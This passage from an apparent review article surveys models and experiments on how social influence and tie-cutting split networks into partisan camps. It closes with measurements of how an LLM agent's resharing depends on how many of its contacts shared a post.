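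In simulations with an average of four ties per agent, the network broke up at a rewiring probability of about 0.38, far below the estimated 2/3. The estimate assumes that every tie is equally likely to join opposing positions, regardless of recent changes nearby, but opposing ties cluster around agents that have recently switched. If an agent disagrees with three of its four contacts and copies one of them, its number of opposing ties falls by two, rather than rising by two as it would if only one contact disagreed. Copying therefore creates fewer opposing ties than the formula assumes, and less rewiring is needed to eliminate them. Vazquez and colleagues attribute the error to correlations that build up during rewiring.

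Durrett and colleagues used a slightly different version of the model, which randomly picks ties between agents who disagree rather than picking agents. At an average degree of four, a standard approximation gave them a critical value of 3/4, but their simulations gave about 0.43. Better approximations exist, but Chodrow and Mucha (2018), in *Local Symmetry and Global Structure in Adaptive Voter Models*, judged that most earlier ones were narrow in scope, computationally demanding or inaccurate. The formula is useful for understanding why a critical value exists, but not for estimating it accurately.

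Large populations separate much faster than they reach agreement. Above the critical value, the time to separate grows only with the logarithm of the population size. Below it, the share of opposing ties levels off, at about a third when nobody rewires and agents have four ties. The numbers on the two sides then drift at random until one side disappears, which Vazquez and colleagues showed takes a time proportional to the population size. Someone who watched a large population for a limited period would therefore see either two separate camps or a lasting, mixed disagreement, and would rarely see the eventual agreement that the model predicts.

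### Where the new partner comes from

To find a like-minded partner, an agent needs some way to learn others' positions in advance. A purchasing assistant might have a directory that lists each supplier's contract format, or it might have to try suppliers at random. Durrett and colleagues compared these two cases in networks of 100,000 agents with an average of four ties each.

When agents rewire to like-minded partners, the outcome changes abruptly at a rewiring probability of 0.43. Above that value, the population splits almost at once, and each side keeps nearly its starting share because rewiring never changes anyone's position and copying has too little time to shift the totals. Below it, the minority almost disappears.

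When an agent replaces a cut tie with a random one, the new partner may also be an opponent, so an evenly divided population needs more rewiring to split quickly. But the minority now also survives below the critical value. At a rewiring probability of 0.5, the sizes of the two sides drift until the smaller has about 12.5% of the population. The last ties between the sides then disappear, which isolates the minority. It ends at about the same size whether it started with 50%, 35% or 20% of the population. A minority that starts below 12.5% separates quickly and keeps roughly its original size.

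At a rewiring probability of 0.3, agents that replace cut ties with like-minded partners reach near-unanimity, while agents that choose new partners at random end up in two camps. Durrett and colleagues called this counterintuitive, since one would expect agents that seek out like-minded partners to divide faster and more permanently. Part of their account still rests on simulation. *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs* proves that both positions survive in very dense networks when new partners are random, but it does not prove that like-minded partners lead to a different result.

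*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) compares a global search, in which agents look for like-minded others across the whole population, with a local search among contacts of contacts, which resembles friend recommendations on social media. They simulated networks of 100 agents, 500 times for each setting. Global search produced the familiar sharp change from one connected population to two camps, and the change came at a higher rewiring probability when agents had more ties. Local search produced many small camps and isolated agents, and the largest connected group shrank gradually as rewiring increased.

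Under local search, agents look for new ties among their contacts' contacts, so an agent that has lost its last tie can neither find others nor be found. Under global search, any like-minded agent can still pick it. The break-up was worse on clustered networks, which began with many triangles. After local rewiring on these networks, the largest camp held only about 8% of the agents. There were fewer camps when agents had more ties. The experiments were small, but Veider and colleagues found similar patterns with 200 and 400 agents.

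*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (2019) also varied how agents find new contacts, testing random choice and two methods based on shared contacts or recommendations. In its model of social media, users see messages and unfollow people they disagree with. Separate groups with different opinions emerged even though the population did not start out polarised.

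### When rewiring stops a threshold cascade

Copying a random contact is a weak stand-in for a threshold. The closest match to the models of Granovetter and Watts is by Min and San Miguel (2023), in *Threshold cascade dynamics on coevolving networks*, who let agents avoid adopters while a new position spreads. All agents have the same threshold $\theta$, and a run starts with a few random adopters. Two things can then happen:

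- At each time step, every tie between an adopter and a non-adopter breaks with probability $p$. The non-adopter replaces it with a tie to a random non-adopter, and the adopter gets no replacement.
- A non-adopter adopts if the share of adopters among its contacts is above $\theta$. It never goes back.

The run ends when no tie joins an adopter to a non-adopter. Here $p$ is the chance that a tie breaks in one step, so its values cannot be compared with those of $p$ in the voter models.

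On a fixed network, Watts's cascade condition requires each tie from an adopter to lead to more than one new tie on average. Call that average $C$. If a share $p$ of the ties break before the position has crossed them, only $(1-p)C$ are left to carry it. The cascade therefore needs $(1-p)C>1$, and rewiring stops it above

$$p_c=1-\frac{1}{C}.$$

For a threshold of 0.18 and random ties with an average degree of 3, $C$ is about 1.94 and $p_c$ is about 0.49. With an average degree of 5, $C$ falls to about 1.33 and $p_c$ to about 0.25. Extra ties can make a threshold cascade easier to stop because they leave fewer agents that a single adopter can convert, whereas in a voter model they make the population harder to break up.

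Cutting ties also narrows the range of networks in which cascades are possible. At the same threshold, setting $p=0.4$ in the formula shrinks Watts's range of average degrees from about 1 to 5.8 down to roughly 1.9 to 4.2. Losing a few ties is enough to cut adopters off in a sparse network, while in a dense one, agents that could have adopted lose the adopting contacts they needed.

Min and San Miguel checked the estimate against simulations of 100,000 agents, about 20 of whom began as adopters. It predicted the boundary between "global cascade" and "no cascade" fairly well, but it understates how many ties rewiring removes. The estimate allows only one step for each tie to break, while a tie to an adopter can last for several steps as the other agent waits for more contacts to adopt, and it can break in any of them.

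Rewiring that is too weak to stop a cascade can also help it spread. With an average degree between about 2 and 4, the final number of adopters at first rose as $p$ increased. When a non-adopter cuts its tie to an adopter and picks a random replacement, it sometimes picks an agent in one of the small, separate pieces of a sparse network. This connects the piece to the main network, so the cascade can reach it later. At an average degree of 3 and $p\approx0.4$, almost the whole population ended up in one connected group of adopters. Just past the critical value of $p$, rewiring kept nearly everyone from adopting.

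### One side recruiting, or both

A failed cascade in this model leaves one large group of non-adopters and many small groups of adopters, rather than a partisan split. When a tie breaks, the adopter loses a contact while the non-adopter replaces it with another non-adopter, so only the non-adopters stay well connected.

In a dispute between two parties, both sides look for new allies and both can lose members. Min and San Miguel contrast their result with the two large camps that form in earlier voter models, and attribute the difference to their agents changing position in only one direction. The size of the starting group probably matters too. Theirs was 0.02% of the population, and the calculation for immediate severance shows that even a far larger minority cannot hold a big camp together if its members are scattered at random. A two-sided model that starts near 50% is the better guide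 to how an evenly divided population separates, even if its response function is less realistic.

*Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model* (Min and San Miguel, 2017), an earlier paper by the same two physicists, comes closer to combining these features. Its agents can switch in both directions, and their response need not be proportional to the share of their contacts who disagree. Depending on that response and the rate of rewiring, the population agrees, splits into separate parts, or stays connected with both positions present. The lifetime of this last state grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population it is effectively permanent. With proportional copying, the corresponding mixture lasts only for a time proportional to population size. The shape of the response therefore matters again once agents cut ties slowly enough for them to respond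 at all.

### Tolerance, habit and chance

In all these models, any disagreement can break a tie. *Consensus formation on adaptive networks* (Kozma and Barrat, 2007) gives agents some tolerance instead. Opinions range from 0 to 1. If two connected agents differ by no more than a tolerance $d$, they can talk and both adopt the midpoint of their opinions. If they differ by more, one of them can drop the other and form a tie to a random agent, which it may also have to drop.

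On a fixed random network with ten ties per agent, general consensus required a tolerance of about 0.26 or more. When agents could rewire their ties, the required tolerance was higher, and it rose as rewiring became easier. An agent that can find someone closer to its own view has less need to keep ties with agents who might gradually have changed that view.

Below that tolerance, rewiring changed the form of the disagreement. On the fixed network, two large groups and many tiny ones remained, because agents with similar opinions were often too far apart to influence each other. Rewiring let such agents find each other, and in one run with a tolerance of 0.15 the tiny groups disappeared. But each remaining group then had no ties to the others, so a later change of mind could not spread between them. This model fits best where the positions are bundles of terms that agents can negotiate, because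 agents cannot meet halfway between two incompatible positions.

Long relations may also be harder to end, and long-held positions harder to give up. *Aging in coevolving voter models* (Min and San Miguel, 2025) adds each effect separately to the two-position voter model. In one version, the chance of cutting a tie to an opponent is divided by a power of the tie's age. If that power is 1, a tie that has lasted ten time units is a tenth as likely to break as a new one. Copying then becomes more common relative to rewiring, and the population stays connected at higher values of $p$. In the other version, agents become less likely to change a position the longer they hold it, and the network breaks up at lower values of $p$.

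Strong ageing of either kind can remove the sharp transition. If the power is 1 or more, the average wait for an event is infinite, and a very large network in which agents only rewire will not finish separating in finite time. A population of AI agents might have either kind of ageing, or neither. A long record of successful trades could make an agent less likely to cut a tie, and a stored history of its past statements could make it less likely to change its position. But an agent that begins each encounter without memory has no reason to treat an old tie differently from a new one.

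Random changes of position can also undo a split. *Noise in Coevolving Networks* (Diakonova, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2014) found that when every agent occasionally changes position at random, the transition to permanent fragmentation disappears. A camp can't stay unanimous, because some member will eventually take the other position and begin to cut and form ties. A finite population then either spends most of its time with one position dominant or keeps breaking up and re-forming. If only some agents change position at random, the transition remains, but a share of the agents end up with no ties, alongside one or two large connected groups. A network that looks fragmented at one moment may therefore be split only temporarily, and researchers would need to observe it repeatedly to tell whether the split is permanent.

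### Positions that never change

If agents never change position, they can only sort themselves by changing ties. Henry, Prałat and Zhang (2011) studied this case in *Emergence of segregation in evolving social networks*, using traits that can differ by degrees. At each step, their model picks a random tie and cuts it with probability $p$ times the distance between its two agents. If the tie is cut, one of the two agents forms a new tie to a random agent. Agents don't look for similar partners, and $p$, their aversion to difference, can be as small as one likes.

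Ties still end up mostly between similar agents. If there are four possible distances, a random network starts with about 25% of its ties at each. In the long run, the shares are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, from the shortest distance to the longest. New ties are equally likely to have any of the four distances, but a tie at distance 4 breaks four times as fast as a tie at distance 1, so the network ends up with a quarter as many of them. Since $p$ multiplies all the breaking rates equally, an aversion of 0.05 leads to the same shares as an aversion of 1, only more slowly.

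This kind of segregation can occur without dividing the network into camps. When traits are evenly spread, each agent is tied to others like it, and the network forms a continuous chain with no border. Distinct clusters appeared when Henry and colleagues gave half of the agents traits near one end of the scale and half near the other. If there are only two incompatible positions and ties between agents that agree never break, the two groups separate completely, because every tie between them eventually breaks.

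A competing source of new ties can prevent complete segregation. *A network model of conviction-driven social segregation* (2018) combines moves that break ties over fixed convictions with moves that follow popularity. Complete segregation set in suddenly once the conviction-driven moves made up a large enough share of the total, even though agents who broke a disagreeing tie chose their new partners at random.

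The assumption that agents never change also matters. A 2016 follow-up to the work of Henry and colleagues, *Homophily, influence and the decay of segregation in self-organizing networks*, proves that in large networks even a very small amount of social influence overcomes the tendency to segregate, including when agents strongly prefer their own kind. In the voter models, however, a little influence is not enough, and two camps form whenever rewiring is common enough.

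The difference probably arises because the network can freeze in some models but not in others. In the 2011 model, every tie carries some risk of breaking, even between very similar agents, and replacements are random. Contacts between the groups therefore keep reappearing, which gives even weak influence unlimited time to have an effect. In the voter models with like-minded partners, ties between agreeing agents never break and new ties form only between agents who agree, so once the last opposing tie breaks, the groups can no longer influence each other. For AI agents whose positions come almost entirely from model bias, treating those positions as fixed traits may be reasonable for a while. If the agents respond to peers even slightly, whether the camps last could depend on whether their platform keeps introducing them to agents on the other side.

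## What has been found in human partisan networks?

Experiments on people support two parts of the theory. Two friends can persuade someone far better than one, and chance can decide which party backs a new issue. There is less evidence that people lose ties across party lines, and the reasons for those losses are unclear. Almost everything researchers know about how persuasion and broken ties combine in partisan networks comes from models.

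### How much a second friend adds

Reinforcement is hard to measure by observation alone. Friends resemble each other, so a person whose friends have all adopted something may have been likely to adopt it anyway. A person with more active friends also has more chances to see a post, so apparent reinforcement could be an effect of attention, as *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) points out.

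In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) used a phone network of 48 million people, with calls and text messages as ties. To control for the resemblance between friends, they randomised whether a person had no, one or two friends whom a marketing campaign for mobile data encouraged to share a coupon. They analysed 2,502,187 people and recorded who redeemed a coupon within seven days.

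Most encouraged friends never redeemed a coupon, so the researchers used the random encouragement to estimate the effect of those who did. One friend who redeemed a coupon raised a person's chance of adopting by 1 percentage point, and two raised it by 6. If each friend had independently had a 1% chance of persuading the person, two would have produced $1-0.99^2$, or about 2%, a third of the measured effect. Over shorter periods, from six hours to two days, the effect of two friends was 2.3 to 2.6 times what independent influence would predict.

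These numbers imply that the second friend persuaded about 5% of the people whom the first had not, five times the first friend's rate. That ratio is well above two, the usual upper limit that Wan and colleagues gave for studies of people. The estimate for two friends is imprecise, but the ratio would still be about 2.7 at the bottom of that estimate's 95% confidence interval.

Still, this is far from a strict threshold, since about 94% of people with two adopting friends did not adopt within the week. The chance of adopting rises steeply with the number of adopting friends, but it starts very low and stays low.

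Encouraging one friend had no measurable effect on a person who shared no other friends with that friend, and the effect grew with the number of friends they shared. Lee and colleagues calculated that shared friends would pass the coupon on themselves far too rarely to explain this result. They think it more likely that people with many shared friends are closer to each other. If so, a tie between two camps probably carries less influence than a tie inside a camp, even before anyone cuts it, because people in different camps usually share few friends.

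Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2020) found signs of reinforcement in a very different setting, farming villages in Malawi. They used a threshold model to choose which farmers to tell about a new agricultural technology, and followed adoption in 200 villages for three years. The results fit a model in which many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt, so the spread can stall if the wrong people get the information.

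An ordinary-looking adoption curve for a whole population is not evidence that a contagion is simple, because the curve can hide the effect of reinforcement. When Lee and colleagues simulated a contagion on a random network, moderate reinforcement produced almost the same curve as no reinforcement. Early on, hardly anyone has two contacts who have adopted, so reinforcement is rare.

Neither experiment involved a dispute. No rival coupon competed for the same customers, and redeeming one was unlikely to cost anybody a friend.

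### Which party backs which issue

In partisan disputes, people may also want to avoid the positions of an opposing group. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested whether chance can decide which party takes which side. They ran two online experiments, with 2,271 and 2,310 participants, recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In each experiment, they randomly divided participants among ten separate "worlds" and asked them about the same 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies.

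In two of the worlds, participants answered without knowing what others thought. In the other eight, the colour of the text showed which party had so far been more likely to agree: blue for Democrats, red for Republicans and purple for a tie. Each answer counted towards the colour the next participant in that world saw.

In the first experiment, this information more than doubled the gap between the parties. The average gap rose from about 10 percentage points to 29 among people who identified strongly with a party, and from 8 to 21 among the rest. No issue divided the parties significantly in the worlds without this information.

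Which party agreed more with a statement was close to arbitrary. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For example, most Democrats supported a statement about student character in one world and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the reverse was true. Across pairs of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree with a given statement differed 49% of the time, about as often as chance would produce.

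The partisan gap in the first ten people's answers predicted the gap among later respondents well, with a correlation of 0.67. Answers in the worlds without information predicted it less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Since 0.43 squared is about 0.18, the 0.18 is probably the share of variance explained, which would make 0.43 the the right figure to compare with 0.67.

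The second experiment reversed this order. Participants first chose an explanation for their party's view, then predicted which party would agree, with a chance to win $100, and gave their own opinion last. Macy and colleagues had expected the game to strengthen social influence, but the game weakened it. In 38% of their predictions, participants went against the trend they had seen, perhaps because the explanation task made them think about the issue itself. The correlation with the first ten movers fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the worlds without information was 0.69. Early chance therefore matters most when people have little other information, and a fairly small change in the task can change how much it matters.

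The design also helped early leads last. A one-point lead produced the same colour as a 40-point lead, so only a run of dissenting answers could change the colour. Macy and colleagues chose this display deliberately. In an earlier experiment with music downloads, participants had seen how popular each song was, and a reanalysis found that the experiment's parallel worlds were slowly becoming more alike. The political worlds, where participants saw only a colour, showed no sign of converging. Early leads might fade more easily among agents that can count their contacts' positions.

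The participants never met, had no ties to lose and saw a summary of each party as a whole, so the set-up is closer to the crowd in Granovetter's model than to a network. It also concerns new issues, and Macy and colleagues don't dispute that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on long-standing ones such as reproductive rights.

### Copying one side and opposing the other

In the experiment, the colour of a statement's text shows only which party agrees with it more. A Democrat who disagrees with a statement in red may be following other Democrats or opposing Republicans, and the experiment can't separate these motives. The difference matters in the model in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025), where people copy their own party and try to differ from the other.

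Party membership is fixed in this model, while positions can change in either direction. When a person reconsiders, let $I_1$ and $I_0$ be the members of their own party who hold positions 1 and 0, each as a share of all the person's contacts. Let $O_1$ and $O_0$ be the same shares for the other party. The person then calculates

$$S=\alpha(I_1-I_0)-\beta(O_1-O_0),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of conformity with their own party and $\beta$ the strength of opposition to the other. They take position 1 if $S$ is above $\delta$, take position 0 if it is below $-\delta$, and otherwise stay as they are. A higher $\delta$ means more inertia.

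For example, let $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.7$ and $\delta=0$, and suppose a person has six contacts in their own party and four in the other. Four of the six hold position 1 and two hold 0. If all four contacts in the other party hold 0, then $S=0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.4=0.44$, and the person takes position 1. If all four hold 1 instead, $S$ is $-0.12$ and the person takes position 0. The person therefore adopts position 1 when four of their ten contacts hold it but not when eight do, whereas in an ordinary threshold model an extra adopter never makes adoption less likely.

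Nettasinghe and colleagues worked out what this leads to when everyone sees everyone, there is no inertia, and the same share of each party, more than half, starts out holding one position. Let $M$ be the size of the larger party divided by the size of the smaller one.

- If $\alpha/\beta$ is greater than $M$, everyone ends up with the position that was more popular at the start.
- If $M$ is greater than both $\alpha/\beta$ and $\beta/\alpha$, the population splits along party lines. The larger party takes the popular position and the smaller one takes the other.
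- If $\beta/\alpha$ is greater than $M$, each party ends up evenly divided within itself, but a small disturbance turns this into a party-line split.

Whether everyone agrees or the population splits along party lines depends on the smaller party. Its members feel a pull towards the popular position proportional to $\alpha$ times the size of their own party, and a push away from it proportional to $\beta$ times the size of the larger one. They keep the popular position only if the pull is stronger, which requires $\alpha/\beta>M$, where $M$ is the larger party's size divided by the smaller's. So agreement is impossible if opposition is stronger than conformity, but stronger conformity doesn't guarantee it. With the values in the example, $\alpha/\beta$ is about 1.14, and everyone agrees only if the larger party has less than about 53% of the population.

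Ties between the parties make agreement harder in this model. If each person has a tie to any given member of their own party with probability $\rho$, and to any given member of the other party with probability $1-\rho$, the strength of conformity is effectively $\alpha\rho$ and that of opposition is $\beta(1-\rho)$. When the larger party has 65% of the population, $M$ is about 1.86. At $\rho=0.7$, the ratio of conformity to opposition is about 2.67, which is above $M$, and the population agrees. At $\rho=0.5$, the ratio falls to 1.14, which is below $M$, and the population splits.

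Cutting ties between the parties would therefore help this population agree, but only if both parties already leaned the same way, because two parties with no contact each follow their own initial majority. In the coevolving voter model, by contrast, cutting ties can permanently separate two camps.

When the parties start with different levels of support, they can also come close to agreement and then divide. Both move towards the same position at first. As the larger party becomes nearly unanimous, the smaller one's opposition grows until that party reverses direction.

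Nettasinghe and colleagues also ran the model on real networks from Facebook and from Brightkite, another social network. But they assigned people to parties at random, so these runs are simulations, not observations of partisans. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in real partisans. The paper cites surveys in which Americans' dislike of the other party has exceeded their warmth towards their own since 2012, but these surveys don't measure how much weight those feelings have in a decision. Someone who detests the other party may still pay no attention to which phone its members buy.

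Some evidence suggests that divided camps stay in contact. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, argue that earlier studies of social media seemed to contradict each other because they did not distinguish hostile interactions from friendly ones. They developed a machine-learning method to do this for debates on Twitter/X. If two camps argue constantly, a network that counts every reply as a tie will look well connected. But hostile contact doesn't show that people take positions in order to oppose each other, since they may have disagreed already.

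### Cascades that people regret

A network can also sort by party when its members don't know each other's party. In *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades*, Tokita, Guess and Tarnita (2021) modelled people who react to news because their friends do and later decide they overreacted.

Each person belongs to one of two political groups and trusts that group's news outlet. In every round, both outlets cover the same story but may rate its importance differently on a scale from 0 to 1. A few people check their outlet directly and react if the story's importance exceeds their personal threshold. Everyone else reacts if the share of their contacts who have reacted exceeds their own threshold. When the cascade ends, one randomly chosen person who reacted checks their own outlet. If the importance it gave the story does not exceed their threshold,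 they cut a tie to a random contact who also reacted. A new tie then joins two random people, so the number of ties stays the same.

For example, a left-wing person has a threshold of 0.5 and five contacts, three of whom react to a story. That is 60%, which is above the threshold, so the person reacts too. The person then finds that the left-wing outlet gave the story an importance of only 0.2 and cuts one of the three contacts. If the right-wing outlet gave it 0.8, right-wing contacts were more likely to react, so the person is more likely to cut a right-wing contact.

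Over three million rounds, this was enough to sort the network by political group unless the two outlets almost always gave stories the same importance. The amount of sorting barely changed when Tokita and colleagues made new ties join people who had reacted in the same way, so broken ties caused most of it.

The two people whose tie broke had taken the same position, but the tie broke because one of them had done so against their own preference. A rule that ends ties only between agents with different positions would never break this tie, and would not account for the resentment of an agent that conformed and regretted it.

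People with low thresholds joined many cascades, regretted many of them and ended up mostly among their own political group, while people with high thresholds kept more ties and connected the two sides. Cascades became smaller as the network changed, so people avoided more stories that their own outlet considered unimportant, but they also missed more of the stories it considered important.

Tokita and colleagues then looked for the predicted losses on Twitter. For six weeks in August and September 2020, they monitored 4,000 people, with 1,000 followers from each of four news outlets. CBS News and USA Today represented similar coverage, and Vox and the Washington Examiner represented more partisan coverage. The researchers recorded who unfollowed each person and checked whether those unfollowers were more likely to have the opposite ideology than that person's followers in general.

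Users who followed the two partisan outlets lost more followers of the opposite ideology than random unfollowing would predict (P = 0.002), while users who followed the other two outlets did not (P = 0.45). The model predicts a difference between the groups, but the direct test of that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (one-tailed P = 0.06). A Bayesian analysis gave a 94% probability that the difference was real. The effect was small, which is consistent with how rarely people unfollow anyone.

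The Twitter data show who lost followers, but not whether those followers had joined a cascade and regretted it. People who follow a partisan outlet may also post more about politics, and others may unfollow them because they dislike the posts. Such deliberate avoidance would produce the same pattern of lost followers. The test therefore provides moderate evidence that networks become sorted as people cut ties, but very little evidence that regret is the cause.

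People can also sort by politics when they form ties. *Homophily in friendship choice during an early life transition* compared students' friends with the make-up of their cohort. In its first study, students who identified with the political left named more friends on the left than the cohort's make-up would predict. The same study found that students also preferred friends who shared some of their personality traits, and that women preferred friends of the same gender, so political similarity may partly be a by-product of other preferences. This evidence concerns how ties begin, so it can't show whether political disagreement later ends them.

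### More friends and more division

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, connect the rise in political polarisation over the past two decades with a doubling in the number of close social ties. People may be less willing to put up with disagreement when they have enough friends to lose some.

Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025) reports on work by three of the institute's own researchers. They combined 30 surveys with more than 57,000 respondents in Europe and the United States, and found that the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. They measured polarisation with Pew Research Center surveys. Between 1999 and 2017, the share of Americans with consistently liberal views rose from 14% to 31%, and the share with consistently conservative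 views rose from 6% to 16%. Both changes sped up sharply between 2008 and 2010.

*A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division* (Petrova, 2026) describes how an increase in social ties could divide a population. In the model, each person holds positions on several issues. A tie is friendly if two people agree on most issues and hostile if they disagree on most. People tend to keep a change of opinion if it brings them closer to their friends or further from their enemies. With few ties, the population contains many small groups with varied opinions. Above a critical number of ties, these merge into two large, mutually hostile groups of about equal size.

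That critical number is uncertain. Complexity Science Hub puts it between three and four close friends, while Petrova gives about five. The observed average of 4.1 falls between these estimates, so whether society has passed the critical number depends on which is right. In Petrova's account, the transition becomes gradual and starts at about 4.5 ties when 2% of the population are influencers who never change their opinions.

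Even if both trends are real, the data cannot show that one caused the other. Smartphones and social media spread in the same years and could have affected friendships and politics separately. The figures are population averages, so they don't show whether the people who gained friends were the ones whose opinions became more one-sided. The polarisation data also cover only the United States, while the friendship data include Europe. A model that reproduces the trend shows only that more ties could be enough to cause it.

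The rise in close friendships is disputed. Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst (2026), in *More social interactions, more polarization*, reply that there is no evidence for it. Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026), in *More connections, higher polarization*, agree that the claim is not fully justified, and point to a long-running debate about whether people have fewer friends than before. They suggest that the number of acquaintances has grown instead. In data from Spanish schools, networks with more weak ties tended to have more status hierarchies, and more hierarchical networks tended to have more hostile relations. But these correlations are based on which pupils like or dislike each other, not on their political opinions.

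Thurner's own explanation is that somebody with two friends will tolerate a lot to keep them, while somebody with five can more easily end a difficult friendship. But in the model, as Petrova describes it, ties only switch between friendly and hostile and are never cut, so it doesn't test whether having more friends makes people quicker to cut ties.

It does predict that division is hard to undo, a property called hysteresis. Once the two large groups have formed, the number of ties has to fall far below the critical value before the groups dissolve. *Explosive opinion spreading with polarization and depolarization via asymmetric perception* (2025) finds something similar in a model where people return to an old opinion at a certain rate. In some versions, a new opinion suddenly takes hold when that rate falls below a critical value, and collapses only when the rate rises to a second, higher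 value.

The survey data can't test this prediction because they record a rise in the number of friends but no later fall. The two groups in Thurner's model still have ties to each other, though hostile ones, unlike the separated camps in coevolving voter models.

### When persuasion and lost ties combine

None of these studies observed people both influencing each other and cutting ties over the same issue. The coupon experiment involved real ties but gave people no reason to end them. Participants in the parallel-worlds study influenced each other but had no ties. The Twitter study recorded broken ties but not changes of position. Of the three mechanisms, reinforcement has the best causal evidence. Arbitrary early influence is well supported for unfamiliar issues. Sorting by party does occur, though its causes are less certain. The claim that all three together produce lasting camps rests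 on models.

In the coupon results, people with two adopting friends were 6 percentage points more likely to adopt, and people with one were 1 point more likely. If someone with two adopting friends lost one before deciding, and then responded like someone with one, the effect would shrink by five-sixths. If friends influenced people independently, it would shrink by only half. This suggests that strong reinforcement makes the spread of a position more vulnerable to lost ties, if losing a friend has the same effect as never having had one. That assumption is doubtful for people, who may resent a friend who left or change their minds to win the friend back.

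## Do AI agents respond to their peers as threshold models assume?

AI agents follow their peers, and their chance of taking a position usually rises along an S-shaped curve as more peers hold it. But on networks, the one AI model tested in detail did not need a fixed share or a fixed number of its contacts to hold a position before taking it. Changing a few words in the prompt can also turn a model that follows a single peer into one that never follows. Researchers know this because they can measure an AI agent's response function directly, which they can rarely do with people.

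### Measuring instead of inferring

Researchers can't get 200 independent answers by asking a person the same question 200 times, because people remember the question. Outside small experiments, researchers have to infer how people respond from their past behavior. The coupon study by Lee, Lazer and Riedl needed 2.5 million people to separate the influence of two friends from that of one.

A language model is easier to study than a person. It calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one accordingly, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the agent keeps no memory, each query is an independent trial. Researchers can change only one number in the prompt, such as how many contacts agree. People may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, whereas a memoryless agent responds to a given prompt with the same probabilities whether it is alone or in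 a population of thousands. However, the measurement holds only for that prompt.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how Mistral 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, responds to its peers. The prompt described the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. It also included a post and how many of the peers the agent followed supported it. The agent had to answer YES or NO to whether it would reshare the post. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

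The researchers asked each question 200 times, which keeps the standard error of each estimate below about 3.5 percentage points. They tested 147 different numbers of contacts, from 1 to 155, and every possible number of supporters among them. This took about two million queries per post. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, they drew the answer at random.

### Two in ten and twenty in a hundred

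A fractional threshold does not describe this model, because agents with the same fraction of contacts sharing a post behaved differently. When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 contacts had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

An absolute threshold does not fit either. With 20 contacts, sharing became more likely than not once 28% to 34% of them had shared. With 50 contacts this took 18% to 29%, and with 152 contacts only 8% to 12%. Converted to numbers, that is about 6 or 7 contacts out of 20, 9 to 15 out of 50, and 12 to 18 out of 152. The required number roughly doubles or triples while the number of contacts grows almost eightfold. (An agent told to maximise engagement might treat 20 supporters as a sign of a popular post, however many peers it follows.)

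The evidence for people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which users' thresholds, measured as a fraction of their contacts, did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had. On Twitter, users with many connections were less likely to share any given message because more messages competed for their attention.

When agents had few contacts, the post mattered more than anything else:

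| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Share of contacts needed with 20 contacts | Initial sharers needed for a global cascade, random network | Initial sharers needed, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 20% | 29% | 10% | 6% |
| Migration must be stopped | 2% | 34% | 21% | 13% |
| The police should be defunded | 23% | 32% | 14% | 10% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 82% | 28% | 6% | 4% |

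The last two columns are calculated from the measured responses, for networks of 1,000 agents with about five or six contacts on average. In these columns, a global cascade is one that reaches at least half of the agents. With 20 contacts the four posts look alike, but with three contacts the post about guns spreads almost like a simple contagion, while the one about stopping migration clearly needs reinforcement. The same model can therefore show both simple and complex contagion, depending on what is spreading. Nobody has checked whether rewording the posts would remove the difference.

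### From one decision to a whole cascade

In the simulated population, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares the post. To predict a cascade, one therefore needs the chance that it has shared by the time $m$ of its $k$ contacts have. Let $f(m,k)$ be the measured chance of sharing in a single decision. The agent has not shared only if it declined every time, so

$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(j,k)\bigr).$$

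Suppose an agent with three contacts decides whether to share each time one of them does. If it hasn't already shared, it does so with probability 0.1 after the first contact shares, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The probability that it declines all three times is $0.9\times0.7\times0.4$, or about 25%. It therefore has about a 75% chance of sharing by the end, even though the chance at any single decision is at most 60%.

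The same numbers fit an agent that draws a threshold once and keeps it, with a 10% chance that the threshold is one contact, 27% that it is two, 38% that it is three, and 25% that the agent can never reach it. Identical AI agents can therefore behave like Granovetter's crowd, with widely varying thresholds, purely because each agent's answers involve chance.

The next step is to find how far the post spreads. Let $\rho_0$ be the share of agents that start the cascade, and $q$ the probability that a random tie leads to an agent that has shared. That agent may be one of the starters. If not, it shares with a probability that depends on its other $k-1$ contacts, each of which has shared with probability $q$. With $p_k$ the share of agents with $k$ contacts and $z$ the average number of contacts, as before,

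$$q=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k\frac{k\,p_k}{z}\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k).$$

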